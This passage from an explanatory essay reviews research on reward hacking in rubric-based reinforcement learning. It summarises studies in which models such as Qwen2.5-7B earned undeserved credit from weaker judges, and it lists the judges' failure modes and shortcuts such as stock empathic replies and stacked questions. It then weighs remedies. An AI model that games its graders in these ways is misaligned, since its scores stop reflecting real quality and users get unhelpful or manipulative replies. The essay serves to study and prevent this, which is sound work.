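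Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions, using either a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, three more capable models checked the criteria for which Qwen had just started to get credit. The table shows how much of the new credit all three rejected.

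| Subject | With the weaker judge | With the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% at first, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | 63% at first, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. On HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The version trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

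The judges' mistakes would be serious in a grader of empathy. In 21% of cases, the judge accepted an answer because it was on the right broad topic. A specificity judge that did this would pass any reply that mentioned the hospice. In another 18%, the judge gave credit for a claim the answer never made. A judge that did this could read a conflict between duty and job into Reply B's "this feels like too much".

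Training with the stronger judge still left problems in the medical run. The three capable models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

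Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were unbalanced. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for things it should get right or avoid. The three tests have the same imbalance, since each checks for something a reply should include. A model trained on them could write long replies full of inferences, steps and questions, and some of these would be wrong or unwelcome.

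The experiment wasn't about empathy, and models did all the judging. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may have affected the exact figures. But larger models showed the same growth in undeserved credit, so the problem was unlikely to be specific to one small model.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

One possible defence is to hide minimal pairs from the model. The model gets only the original message, but the judge scores its reply against both that message and a changed version, and the reward depends on the difference between the two scores. A stock reply then earns nothing for specificity. If some of the changes are unimportant, such as Tuesday for Monday, the model also loses points for details that only repeat the message.

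The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. After they trained a reward model with replies borrowed from other prompts, it was less likely to favor a reply because of a planted opening phrase. This is promising, but their test used general chat. In EMPA's attack tests, scores usually fell when empty, empathic-sounding replies replaced real ones, but nobody had trained a model to find those attacks.

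Training on hidden pairs could also teach the model to sound certain. "You want to be with him more than anything" fits the estranged version even worse than the tentative "It sounds as if being with him conflicts with keeping your job," so it would get a larger difference. The reward would need a penalty for claims the message doesn't support.

More direct evidence supports changing the judge. The stronger judge in the medical experiment gave about one seventh as many undeserved credits as the weaker one. The tricks described in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* also worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5 than on the small judge. But the researchers didn't train against Claude, so its own weaknesses were not tested. Alternating between judges may help less than it seems, because the weaker and stronger medical judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

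In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in a judge and watch for when a model starts to exploit it. The same method could show how quickly a supportive model learns to exploit a judge's bias toward replies that end with a question.

Other proposals change the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge scores a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model can't aim at a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows how to repair faulty criteria before training. For empathy, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents CARE, which writes new criteria for each turn of a conversation. Adding CARE to RLVER improved results on three benchmarks, including EMPA, according to three language-model judges. Its developers warn that a reward that adapts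 to the user could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

Scoring whole conversations makes it possible to reward questions that prove useful later, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* found many of the same shortcuts, including stacked questions, when the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward was the average score of the individual replies, so a needless question could be rewarded whatever the patient answered. The result shows that longer conversations aren't enough to prevent these shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out a reward based on how the conversation turns out. RLVER has such a reward, and some of its models still settled on reassurance.

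The same researchers had more success with penalties for patterns that emerged during training. *PEER* similarly proposes lowering the reward for replies that resemble earlier turns or the model's other attempts. Zhan and colleagues propose a bonus for changing tactics from one turn to the next. These methods deal with repetition, which is only part of the problem. A model could avoid repeating itself by rotating through stock phrases, and a penalty for asking questions could suppress the question about days or months.

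The form of the reward matters too. In *Echo-N1*, training was more robust when the grader compared replies with a reference answer and gave a pass or fail. With a pass or fail, the model has less to gain from adding more of whatever the grader rewards. But there are many good ways to answer someone whose father is dying, and comparing replies with a reference answer can penalise good ones that take a different approach.

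Researchers can also stop training before the reward becomes misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable the same answers were under the model without the rubric. With the weaker judge, this gap stopped shrinking around when the answers stopped improving, though the reward kept rising. The method needs no outside judge, but it can only show when a model has learned what it can from a rubric. It wouldn't show that the rubric gives higher scores to replies like Reply F.
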